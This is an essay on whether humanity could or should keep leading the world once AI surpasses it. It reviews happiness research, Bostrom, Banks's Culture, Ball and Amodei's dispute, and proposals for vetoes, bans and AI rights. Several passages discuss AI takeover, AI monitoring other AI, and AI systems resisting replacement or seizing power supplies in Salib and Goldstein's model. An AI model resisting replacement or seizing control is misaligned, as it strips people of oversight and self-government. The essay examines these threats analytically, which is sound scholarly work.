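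The philosopher Luciano Floridi later added Turing to Freud's list. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), he argued that computers had ended humanity's unrivalled position in processing information, just as Copernicus had ended its position at the centre of the universe. The demotion, on his account, began decades before a machine could hold a decent conversation, and people have mostly responded to computers by buying them.

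In *Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution*, Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, describe recent AI as the fourth discovery or event to remove humans from a special place they believed they held, in this case as the most intelligent beings. The paper recalls that the Inquisition tried Galileo in 1633 and that Bishop Wilberforce ridiculed Darwin's theory at Oxford in 1860. It argues that societies resisted each earlier change in view before absorbing it, and may well absorb this one too. It adds that dignity need not depend on being the cleverest, and that people could take pride in wisdom, empathy and ethical responsibility.

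The history is a weak guide to what would happen if humans lost primacy, because Copernicus and Darwin changed what people believed about their place in the world without taking away any of their power. If anything, the sciences that humbled humanity made it much more powerful. It isn't even certain that Copernicus's theory hurt human pride in the way Freud imagined, since in the older cosmology the centre of the universe was also its lowest point, the furthest from heaven.

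People could also reject these demotions without harm. Many religious believers still reject Darwin's account and live perfectly good lives. Nobody could cope with AI leadership by refusing to believe in it, because the systems would go on running the economy regardless. Cambria and colleagues partly recognise the difference. They describe the earlier wounds as mainly epistemic, changing what people believed, and say that this one also has practical consequences, which people meet every day at work. They also imagine a world in which AI does better than humans in every cognitive domain, including ethical deliberation. It is hard to see how people in that world could console themselves with their own wisdom.

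Turing had noticed the same difference in 1950. He wrote that if someone could prove humans necessarily superior, there would be "no danger of [Man] losing his commanding position". People can lose a commanding position whatever they believe about it. A year later, in a lecture in Manchester, Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

The earlier challenges to the idea that humans are central suggest only that people can probably get used to the thought that something else is more intelligent than they are. Judging by how people treat their computers, they have begun to do so.

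### How well people recover from losses

Psychologists' studies of losses that do change people's daily lives are a better guide. The most famous is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 people who had won large sums in the Illinois lottery, 29 who had been paralysed in accidents, and 22 others for comparison, and asked them to rate their happiness from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.00 and the comparison group 3.82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The winners also reported less pleasure than the comparison group from ordinary things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend. The paralysed group averaged 2.96.

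The paralyzed accident victims were clearly less happy than the lottery winners, although popular accounts often say the two groups ended up equally happy. The victims were still above the middle of the scale. The study was small and measured each person only once, so it can't show whether anyone recovered.

In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested whether people can predict how long a misfortune will make them unhappy. In one of their six studies, assistant professors expected to be much less happy for the next five years if their university refused them tenure, a permanent post, than if it granted it. But former assistant professors whom the university had turned down within the last five years were not significantly less happy than those it had promoted. In another study, students in love overestimated how unhappy they would be two months after a break-up.

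Gilbert and colleagues explain these errors with what they call the psychological immune system. After a disappointment, people reinterpret what happened. The rejected professor decides that he never much liked the department and now has more time for his family. People don't notice themselves doing this, so they don't account for it when they imagine a future loss, and they expect the pain to last.

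This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that people would find AI leadership unbearable, including Harari's prediction that kindly aliens would cause terror. But the rejected professors could teach at another university or do well in another profession. If AI systems were better than people at nearly everything, a person could still reinterpret his situation, but he would have less basis for a favorable view of it. Some philosophers would say that his contentment was only an adaptive preference.

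Larger studies suggest that recovery has limits. In *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), Richard Lucas and colleagues used a German survey that had questioned more than 24,000 people over fifteen years, which let them compare the same people before, during and after unemployment. Life satisfaction fell sharply when people lost their jobs and then moved back towards its former level, as Brickman would have expected. On average, though, it did not fully recover, even after people found work again. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly the next time. In later work with German and British surveys, Lucas found that people who became disabled recovered very little of the satisfaction they had lost.

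Unemployment resembles the loss of primacy in that an unemployed person finds that others can manage without them. People who lost their jobs did not fully recover their happiness once they had wages again, so lost income presumably doesn't fully explain their unhappiness, though some of them may have had to take worse jobs. Unemployment is probably harder to bear than the loss of primacy, because an unemployed person can envy neighbours who still have work, whereas all of humanity would lose its lead together. I would guess that AI systems could harm people's happiness more by taking their jobs than by taking over the direction of history, but no one has measured how losing that role would affect happiness.

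All of these studies are also about people who lost something they once had, so they apply more to the generation that lives through the change than to the teacher.

### What would be left to do

Even people who were happy with AI leadership would need something to do with their days. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, well known for his warnings about superintelligence, asks what people would do if it went well. He imagines a "solved world" that is "post-instrumental", meaning that nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose.

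In shallow redundancy, one of two kinds that Bostrom distinguishes, machines do all the jobs. People would then need another source of income and a culture that taught them to enjoy leisure, and he thinks this problem is relatively superficial. Miloš Agatonović (2025) is more concerned in an article on Bostrom's book, because work has traditionally been one of the ways people realise themselves.

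Shallow redundancy would give people more time for leisure, but deep redundancy would give them less reason to do many of the things they now do for leisure. Much of what people do in their free time has a practical point, as a newsletter's *New Book Summary* explains with the examples of shopping, exercise and learning. A woman who runs to stay healthy might stop if a pill kept her just as healthy. A man might spend Saturday choosing a sofa, but an AI system that knew his taste better than he did could pick one he would like more. Someone learning Portuguese might wonder why she was bothering if a machine could put the language into her head overnight.

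Bostrom proposes "five rings of defence" against futility, The Independent reports. Two of them concern experience. People could feel pleasure, and with enhanced minds they could appreciate the beauty of nature or quantum physics in ways that nobody can now. A third is autotelic activity, which people enjoy for its own sake. For those who bore easily, Bostrom's suggestions include building sandcastles, watching birds and witty banter, according to a blog review by Daniel S. Smith.

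The other two defences restore some purpose. One is artificial purpose, which a person adopts in order to have something to strive for. People find meaning in climbing Everest on foot, even though nobody needs to climb it and a helicopter would be easier. Chess players also still compete with one another, although computers now play better than they do. The last defence, which Bostrom calls sociocultural entanglement, is that some things are worth doing only if a particular person does them. If a man carves a toy for his granddaughter, a better toy from a machine is no substitute, because she wants the one he made. Similarly, a person can't attend a friend's funeral by sending a robot.

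This last defence seems to me the strongest, because it depends only on people continuing to care what other people do, so greater intelligence doesn't weaken it. None of the five requires humans to lead the world, so if Bostrom is right, people could have lives full of purpose without doing so. But these purposes are mostly private. The cancer researcher whose work AI systems had taken over could go mountaineering, but she would know it was a substitute for her work. People like her are a minority, though probably a larger one than Fukuyama's seekers of glory.

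Bostrom also considers a more drastic remedy for her, a "plastic" utopia in which technology lets people alter their own minds. She could then remove her boredom, or even her wish to be of use to the world. She would adjust completely, but only in the sense that the person who minded would no longer be there. Bostrom does not choose among these possibilities. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Hanson quotes a reviewer who complained that Bostrom's book, after a long build-up, leaves its central question unanswered and runs out of time on page 427.

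### The Culture

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined in detail a world much like Bostrom's, in a series of books published between 1987 and 2012. His *A few notes on The Culture* describes the Culture as a civilisation of seven or eight humanoid species whose space-dwelling members formed a federation some nine thousand years earlier. Its citizens do not need to work, and medicine can cure any illness they have. They live mostly on Orbitals, enormous rings that circle stars, and AI systems called Minds govern them. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, describes the Minds as having almost infinite scope and power.

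The Culture's citizens have survival, welfare and a great deal of personal control, but not much influence. According to an encyclopedia entry on *The Culture*, few biological characters take part in high-level decisions. The exceptions are a vote on whether to go to war and a handful of humans with exceptional judgment. Fetlińska notes in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* that the machines are the protagonists of *Excession* (1996), and quotes a critic who says that they play out the main plot over the humans' heads.

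Some of the Culture's enemies in the novels argue that its humans are no more than pets of the Minds, or parasites on them, according to The Daily Omnivore's *The Culture* (2012). Unlike pets, the citizens decide for themselves where to live, whether to have children and when to die, and the Minds consider it disgraceful to read a person's thoughts without permission. But the citizens do resemble pets in that they live as well as they do because the Minds, which are far more powerful and could manage without them, are fond of them. "Parasite" is a harsher word for this dependence. Neither word shows that the citizens are unhappy, and Nietzsche, who would have called them last men, would have expected them to be content.

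Banks seems to have seen that a few people in the Culture would mind no longer shaping history. The hero of *The Player of Games* (1988) is a brilliant games player bored with winning. An agency of the Culture manoeuvres him into travelling to a cruel empire that chooses its rulers through a vast game, and his success there helps to bring the empire down. He has shaped history as much as almost any human in the novels, but he learns only late in the story what the machines wanted him for. It is hard to say whether this counts as a purpose of his own, though it at least offers restless people something more interesting than pastimes.

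The Culture's citizens are content and its Minds are kind because Banks wrote them that way, so the novels can't show that real people would adjust. They do show that a comfortable life under superior minds is coherent enough to describe at length, and attractive enough that many readers would like to move there. They also show how hard it would be for the residents to know whether they still had any power. Characters in the books wonder whether the Minds secretly steer the Culture's democracy. If the vote on the war was genuine, humans could still change the course of events by wanting something else, so they had not entirely lost their primacy. They had lost it if the Minds arranged the result, but the voters would have felt the same either way.

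## The view that humans must keep the lead

A person can believe that nearly everyone would be happy in Banks's Culture and still think that humans should not give up the lead to get there. On this view, the schoolteacher and everyone else have lost something they were entitled to keep, and her not missing it doesn't make the loss right.

Dean Ball gives the fullest recent statement of the view in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from his Harvard lecture. He works for OpenAI, which published the essay with an opening note that the views are his and not necessarily the company's. In August, Ball (2026) had described his team's job there as working out how to restructure a free society so that people keep their rights and agency (*Introducing Intelligence Age*).

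### What Ball thinks AI builders assume

Ball does not accuse anyone of a plot. He thinks that people who build AI have mostly accepted a series of steps, often without noticing. AI systems will come to have better judgment than people. Competition will push owners to hand over their companies, and governments will follow because the machines will run public institutions better too. At best, the machines will be kind. Ball borrows a phrase for such a machine from Richard Brautigan's poem about "machines of loving grace". (Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, gave one of his best-known essays the same title.)

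Because of that last step, Ball doesn't think aligning AI systems with human aims would be enough. He writes in Hyperdimensional that even after extraordinary progress on alignment, people could find that they had submitted to a new kind of "machine entity".

It is hard to tell how many AI builders assume all this. Ball cites no survey and treats their silence as a sign that they hold the belief, but they would be just as silent if they had never thought about it. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, gives the less flattering explanation that technology leaders promote the ideas that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep people safe from it.

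Ball offers some evidence against inevitability. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports him telling his audience that if someone had described today's AI to a believer in the silent consensus five or ten years ago, the believer would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is now. That is a fair point about how fast AI displaces workers, but it is weaker evidence about who leads, because a company could keep all its staff while its AI systems made the decisions.

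Ball also rejects the claim, common among people who expect humans to stay in charge, that AI is a mere tool that recognises patterns and understands nothing. He calls this complacency, now that AI systems are making progress on problems people had failed to solve for centuries. He therefore needs a reason for humans to lead that would still hold if machines were better at everything.

### Whether humanity's past gives it a right to lead

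His first reason is history. Humans built the first societies out of dirt and stone, discovered morality and law, made music, and made and recorded history. Ball calls the result an inheritance and living people its stewards. Their claim to it never depended on their intelligence, so they don't lose it when something more intelligent appears.

Hereditary rulers, however, have used much the same argument. A duke's ancestors may well have drained the marsh and built the castle, but few people now think this entitles him to govern the county. Most people alive today did none of the things on Ball's list either. They belong to the species that did them, as the duke belongs to his family.

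Ball could answer that the duke claims to govern other people, while humanity claims only to govern itself. This seems right, and it saves a good part of the argument. A family can refuse to let a cleverer stranger manage their house without having to prove that they manage it well. But they could refuse just as firmly if they had bought the house last week. The right to govern oneself doesn't depend on a glorious past, so the history adds little to the argument.

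The idea of stewardship may even count against Ball's view. Museum trustees would have good reason to appoint someone who could preserve the paintings far better than they could, and advocates of a handover say roughly the same about civilisation. Ball's best reply is in a phrase he takes from the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott, "the conversation of mankind". People can't preserve a conversation by leaving it to better talkers. If their inheritance is partly the activity of arguing, inventing and deciding, they can preserve it only by continuing to do those things.

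Ball concedes that machines that have read nearly the whole written record are, in some sense, heirs too. In the lecture, according to The Harvard Salient, he said that AI systems might join the conversation but must recognise that it is a human one. Robin Hanson, who counts AIs as humanity's literal descendants, would see no reason for this condition.

The claim would also weaken with time, because if the right to lead belongs to those who made history, AI systems would have a stronger claim as they made more of it. By the time the teacher is at work, her pupils might be learning science that machines mostly discovered. Ball's argument from the past is therefore most useful while people still have the lead, and would do little to help them regain it.

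The Harvard Salient agrees with Ball's conclusion but criticizes his argument for leaving out virtue and value. Ball's list of what humans brought to history does include fighting and envy. Without some account of which parts of the past are worth continuing, it is hard to say why humans should carry on.

A more modest argument for keeping the lead does not require humans to have earned anything. The bioethicist Nick Agar used it in 2010 against radically enhancing human beings, and *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes 2026) uses it against superintelligence. Agar held that people's values are anchored in what they are, which he called species-relativism. On this view, people have no reason to want to become something else and no obligation to create beings that would replace or govern them. Even if such beings meant well, people would still be living under their rule. This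 is a good answer to the claim that humans have a duty to make way, but it shows only that they may refuse. It does not show that a generation that freely chose to step aside would have done anything wrong, and Ball thinks it would have.

### A citizen's standing

Ball's second reason is better. He writes that he does not lose his standing as a citizen "because my neighbor has better judgment", and sees no reason why a more intelligent machine should change that. Modern democracies already work this way, since citizens don't have to pass an exam to vote.

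The principle arguably holds even when the gap in ability is enormous. A surgeon may know far more about a patient's heart than the patient does, but she needs his consent to operate, and would need it however much more she knew. One might object that parents are generally allowed to overrule small children, and that a superintelligence might be further above an adult than the adult is above a toddler. But parents have this authority partly because children can't yet run their own lives and will one day be able to, so medicine is the closer comparison.

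However, the comparison with the neighbour shows only that a citizen should keep her vote, not that humans together must keep the lead. If AI systems became citizens and outnumbered people, each person could keep the standing Ball describes while humanity lost its lead. The teacher, for example, has a vote but uses it to decide about the swimming pool. To argue for human primacy, Ball would also have to claim that machines cannot be citizens, or that human votes must continue to decide the most important matters. Amodei has argued for something close to the second claim.

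### The Axios report and Amodei's reply

Amodei was answering a story published on 25 November by the American news site Axios, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, it reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity would safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, instead of fighting to keep it. Critics, not the employees, spoke of forfeiting free will, which they saw at the bottom of a slippery slope. That phrase describes the danger poorly, since the teacher has as much free will as anyone today.

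Mills also collected Amodei's own statements. In February, Amodei told The New York Times that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. He told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described one possible economy in which AI systems hand out resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An old company slide that came out in a lawsuit described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A spokesperson replied that Amodei had often called for human control of AI, and that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

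Amodei answered the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that turning over governance to AI was a terrible idea. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks that even if it were true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks this argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

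This argument is stronger than the one from inheritance because it doesn't depend on who built civilisation, and because Amodei grants his opponents their best premise, that an AI system could be wise and kind. People usually object to autocrats because they tend to govern badly and because they have no right to govern even when they do it well. Amodei needs only the second objection. The long record of famines, purges and foolish wars supports the first, but it is weak evidence about an AI system that really was wise and kind.

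Amodei's argument will not persuade someone who values democracy only for its results. Even people who value it for its own sake may hesitate at the word "never". Suppose government by AI would reliably prevent nuclear war and elected governments would not. Amodei's principle commits him to keeping the elected governments, and he does not say how many lives he would risk for that.

Amodei would also have to decide what to do if a democracy voted for a handover. The vote would be legitimate, yet it would take self-determination away from everyone who came later. John Stuart Mill argued that a person's freedom does not include the freedom to sell himself into slavery, and Amodei could say something similar about electorates. But he would then be overruling a majority in the name of self-government. This problem may arise soon. Will Marshall wrote in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (TIME,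 1 December 2026) that the world's most important decisions could soon pass from people to AI systems.

### Delegating tasks and delegating government

Amodei thinks Axios conflated an AI system that governs the world with one that drives a car, designs a cancer drug or writes a whole piece of software. He opposes the first outright. His view of the second is mixed, since automation will save lives but may also destroy jobs too quickly, and people may want to keep doing some things themselves even if AI does them better. He would leave such decisions to governments, companies and individual consumers.

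The distinction is clear enough for a car. But Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry is finding the two questions increasingly hard to separate. In the company Ball imagines, the owners delegate research, then contracts, then the allocation of capital. Each of these is a task, and nobody ever delegates government. Yet whoever allocates the capital of a whole economy affects people's lives as much as most legislatures do. The economy in *Machines of Loving Grace* raises the same difficulty, because deciding how much each person receives looks a lot like governing. Amodei's reply cites that essay for its section on reviving democracy but does not discuss its economy.

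A workable line between delegating a task and delegating government might depend on whether people can take the decision back, whatever they call the arrangement. Voters who let machines allocate resources have delegated a task only as long as they could cancel the allocation the next year and live with the result.

Amodei comes close to this view when he discusses AI that builds more AI. He says such systems might improve faster than people can control, and that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Writing code is still a task as long as people review it, understand what they are approving, and can reject it.

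### Rivals who agree

Amodei denied holding the view that Axios described, but his post does not address whether some of his employees hold it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, says the denial fits Amodei's other public statements but wonders what democratic control would mean in practice. He also reports that Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, denies and disavows the silent consensus.

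Nearly everyone in this dispute works for one of several competing AI companies. Alexandr Wang, who wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, leads AI at Meta. Ball works at OpenAI, as does Sam Altman, who said he wants people to have agency over the future. Mowshowitz thinks the views that the Axios report attributes to "top AI executives" mostly come from OpenAI. Anthropic first sold shares to the public six days before the report. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz put OpenAI's newest model level with Anthropic's on one index of capability and three points behind on another. Companies with such similar products have a reason to look for other ways to seem different.

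Amodei himself, who had a newly listed company to defend, accused some chief executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" while selling products that automate just as much as his do. He called this "vibes-based" positioning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him.

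Companies' sacrifices are better evidence than their leaders' statements. Amodei points out that Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons, even under threat of legal sanctions. Ball told Persuasion that the dispute went back to a June 2024 contract with the Department of Defense that restricted the use of Claude for such weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security after the break-in at Hugging Face. Both decisions were sacrifices, but neither shows what the company would do if human control meant losing the race to build superintelligence.

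The executives also have a political reason to speak up for humans. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately worry that talk of handing over decisions will feed a public backlash. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, has already said that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". A gift from God would not lapse when something cleverer appeared. Believers therefore have a reason for humans to keep the lead that Ball's history does not provide, though others have no reason to accept it.

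Critics outside the industry don't see much difference between the companies. In an interview with Hedges (2026), *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, the Harvard historian Jill Lepore connects Silicon Valley's leaders with the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century and says they want to replace liberal democracy with automated systems. If she is right, the executives who now defend human agency have been working against it for some time.

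### Whether anyone has another plan

Mowshowitz also dislikes the idea of a handover, but he makes the more practical objection that the leaders who reject it have no alternative plan. He says they know the public doesn't want a handover, so they speak vaguely of doing something democratic and hope that people will work out the rest later with help from wiser AI systems. He sums up the companies' position as "The Plan is No Plan". He thinks every alternative he has come across, except not building superintelligent AI, either involves something worse or would soon fail.

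People inside the companies have confirmed part of this. In September the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Singh, 2026, *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*). If Anthropic cannot yet make a superintelligence do what people intend, it can hardly promise that people will stay in charge of one. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that it is easy to oppose handing off to AI in principle, but that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to it, whatever they set out to do, because those that bet on it have done best.

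Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has a more definite proposal. As Mowshowitz describes it, people would use AI systems to monitor and control other AI systems. Well-behaved systems would stay ahead of badly behaved ones and use their advantage to keep the others too weak to endanger the world. Barak admits that this will fail on the present path. It would need a limit on how fast AI improves, and he does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz thinks Barak's post is excellent of its kind but still counts it as proof that there is no plan.

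Even if Barak's scheme worked, people would depend for their safety on machines stronger than themselves, much as some Roman emperors depended on the Praetorian Guard. Although the guard obeyed most emperors most of the time, it killed several of them.

Suleyman would avoid the problem by building a different kind of AI. His "Humanist Superintelligence" would consist of systems for particular fields such as medicine, according to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026). A system that diagnoses heart disease better than any doctor would not take over the direction of history. He argues that "You can't steer something you can't control", so companies should learn to set enforceable limits on what AI systems can do before trying to give them good values. But he rejects general systems that set their own objectives, so despite the name "superintelligence"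 he is recommending much the same course as Mowshowitz. He also can't stop a competitor from building such general systems.

### Pacing and prohibition

If competition pushes companies towards a handover, they could agree to slow down. Amodei called for this in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed letting independent evaluators into the laboratories, setting up a common standards body and seeking an international agreement that includes China, according to Links' *The silent bomb*, a socialist commentary. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call within hours, but Donald Trump called such warnings a hoax.

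OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written a few days earlier that no laboratory understood alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the companies had common safety standards, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*.

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks they should probably slow AI development now, until they have the security and governance they would need to slow it sharply later. He also argues that shutting down a hostile swarm of AI systems would be harder than it sounds.

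Christiano worries that machines may seize power. Slowing AI development is a good response to that danger if researchers can use the extra time to make AI systems safe. It is a less complete response to Ball's fear that people would voluntarily hand power to safe machines, because it gives them more time to find an arrangement in which they keep the lead but doesn't supply one. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai thinks some problems that would remain even without a takeover may need a pause of several decades. One of these is the concentration of power, which the economics of advanced AI may favour so strongly that there is no good solution.

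A ban on developing superintelligence would protect human primacy more directly. Links reports that tens of thousands of people, including leading scientists, have signed a statement demanding such a ban until there is scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and under control. The condition about control matters most here, because people could lose the lead even to a safe superintelligence that looked after them very well, if it took no instructions.

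Under a ban, the cancer researcher would keep her work, but some of her patients might die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured. Governments would also have to enforce the ban on one another for as long as they wanted humans to keep the lead, since a country or company that cheated could gain a great deal. These drawbacks don't refute Mowshowitz, who claims only that the other plans are worse.

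Enforcement could also concentrate power in the hands of a few people. The Harvard Crimson reports that Ball, who thinks of himself as a defender of free society, told his audience that "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies began to beat human ones. According to The Harvard Salient, he discussed restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. He preferred agreements and incentives to direct regulation because he feared a crackdown would drive development underground, as the war on drugs did to the drug trade. The reviewer replied that this would give a few companies, presumably including Ball's own employer, a monopoly at public expense. Humans would still lead the world, but the teacher might have no more say than she has under the AI systems.

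## The view that humans and AI can share influence

Some people hope that humans and AI systems could divide the world's affairs much as Switzerland's cantons and federal government divide the country's. The cantons run their own schools and police, the federal government conducts foreign policy, and neither level can simply abolish the other. Under such an arrangement, humans would not have to forbid superintelligence to keep some influence over history. The proposals differ in which affairs they leave to humans, and all of them need a reason why humans would keep control of those affairs.

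### Vetoes, reserved domains and advice

AI systems could run most things while humans kept a veto over constitutional questions, such as who may vote, who commands the army and what powers the AI systems have. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* recommends something similar for public administration. Officials could use AI to reach decisions, but humans would keep authority over those decisions, and citizens would be able to understand the reasoning well enough to contest it.

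If humans keep a veto over AI, someone has to hold it. The political scientist Andy Hall, writing in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), describes three ways in which AI could produce a dictator. A company could control the decisive system, a government could control it, or the system could pursue its own goals. A veto held by a company or a president would guard only against the last of these. The political theorist Landemore, known for her work on citizens' assemblies, argues for including the public in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Citizens' assemblies bring together ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, to study a question and recommend an answer. At present, companies settle many questions about AI governance alone. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) criticizes them for doing so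 behind closed doors, on schedules the public does not set.

A veto lets people stop things but not start them, and it can lapse if nobody uses it. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, and a king who did so today would be more likely to lose the throne than to stop the bill.

Humans could instead reserve whole subjects for themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests laws that would limit how far AI systems may act on their own in certain domains, require human oversight of critical decisions, and restrict what AI systems may own. Taxes on AI revenue could pay for human work in important fields. People would then decide everything inside the reserved domains and perhaps very little outside them. The teacher's town already has such a domain, the swimming pool. She would have a real share in shaping history only if the reserved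 domains included subjects such as war or the direction of science. A country that made worse decisions on those subjects than its neighbours would suffer badly for it.

Dario Amodei would leave political decisions to human voters and use AI to advise them. In a reply to Axios quoted in Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, he says that AI could aggregate citizens' opinions, resolve conflicts and look for compromises. Google DeepMind has built a system of this kind, the Habermas Machine, which helps large groups find statements they can agree on. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* suggests that such tools could let the public deliberate on a scale that once seemed impossible.

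Humans would formally make every decision under this arrangement, but much would depend on who chose the facts and drafted the options. *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, in the Journal of Democracy, describes a hypothetical referendum campaign in which AI-generated mothers, soldiers and factory workers argue in flawless local dialects across thousands of forums, until voters believe that nearly everyone agrees. Real people would still cast the votes, but if AI systems can talk voters out of wanting something else, humans have lost their primacy. Kulveit and colleagues propose giving people AI delegates that would argue for their interests and keep pace with other machines. A voter with her own delegate would be safer from such a campaign, provided she could tell whether the delegate was really working for her.

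### Rights and trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein treat AI systems more as trading partners than as advisers. They would give rights to systems that are at least as capable as people and can carry out long-term plans. These systems could make contracts, own property, and sue anyone who wronged them, as corporations already can.

Salib and Goldstein's aim is to protect humans. Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by only 40 percent, the owner benefits from replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent, and a system that can foresee this benefits from resisting. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. If humans and AI leave each other alone, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If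 both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would be better off at peace.

A treaty against attacking would not help, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue over it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one where an AI system supplies a cancer cure in exchange for computing power. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, slightly more than it would have gained from a successful attack. Peace then becomes a stable outcome, though war remains one too, because a side that expects an attack still does best to attack.

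The figures are illustrative, but the argument works only if both sides are very patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just raise the number of trades required. That is true only if the discount is small enough. If each trade counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. A 0.1 percent chance, at every round, that trading will stop for good has the same effect. With these payoffs, peace is worth more than attacking only if the loss per round is below 0.06 percent. Both sides would therefore have to expect the arrangement to last a long time, which is hard when one of them is rapidly becoming more capable.

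Humans would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage might give them something even if machines did everything better. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI system whose main goal was to discover prime numbers might give people the formula for a vaccine in return for looking after its servers, which would free computing power for finding primes.

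Trade restrains a system only if people don't use up whatever the system is short of. People can live without computer chips, so a system short of chips would gain by hiring them. But people need energy to live, and Salib and Goldstein concede that a system short of energy would have reason to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Trade also wouldn't restrain a system so strong that it could win a war with almost no loss to itself. Their proposal is meant for systems that are strong enough to threaten people but still need them.

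Salib and Goldstein cite some encouraging evidence about humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases could double its numbers overnight, as AI systems could by copying themselves. Salib and Goldstein recognize this danger and would deny AI systems any right to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their affairs private.

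They also think AI systems could probably do without political rights, so people would still elect the governments that wrote the laws. People would then have far more influence than the teacher has. But if AI systems did most of the profitable work and kept the proceeds, they could come to own most of the economy. They would then have the money and the motive to change the laws that restrained them. Corporations can't vote either, but they have often got laws changed.

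### Joining the machines

Some people would rather become more like machines than bargain with them. Elon Musk has said for over a decade that superintelligence would make people "like pet Labradors", but he also backs technology to amplify the brain with machine computation, according to an Axios passage that Mowshowitz quotes. In his Harvard lecture, Dean Ball expressed a milder hope that AI would help people ask "new and bolder questions", so that each became "a man expanded". The reviewer for The Harvard Salient couldn't tell exactly what he meant.

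If enhancement worked, enhanced people would make the decisions, and humans, somewhat altered, would remain the main shapers of history. But the brain would probably be the slowest part of the enhanced mind. A woman whose implant did most of her thinking would be in much the same position as the owners of Ball's company, with the same reason to stop interfering.

Robin Hanson expects emulated brains, which he calls ems, to take over most work, and they would not have that bottleneck. According to Kulveit and colleagues, his book about ems describes a world where competition favours short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. The people who were copied would have shaped the future in a sense, but nearly everyone else would have no part in shaping it.

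### How humans could lose their share

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper released in January 2025 and written mostly by people who work on AI, makes the strongest argument that none of these arrangements would last. It argues that humans could lose nearly all their influence even if no AI system rebelled and each one did what its operators asked. The machine-learning conference ICML later published a version as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

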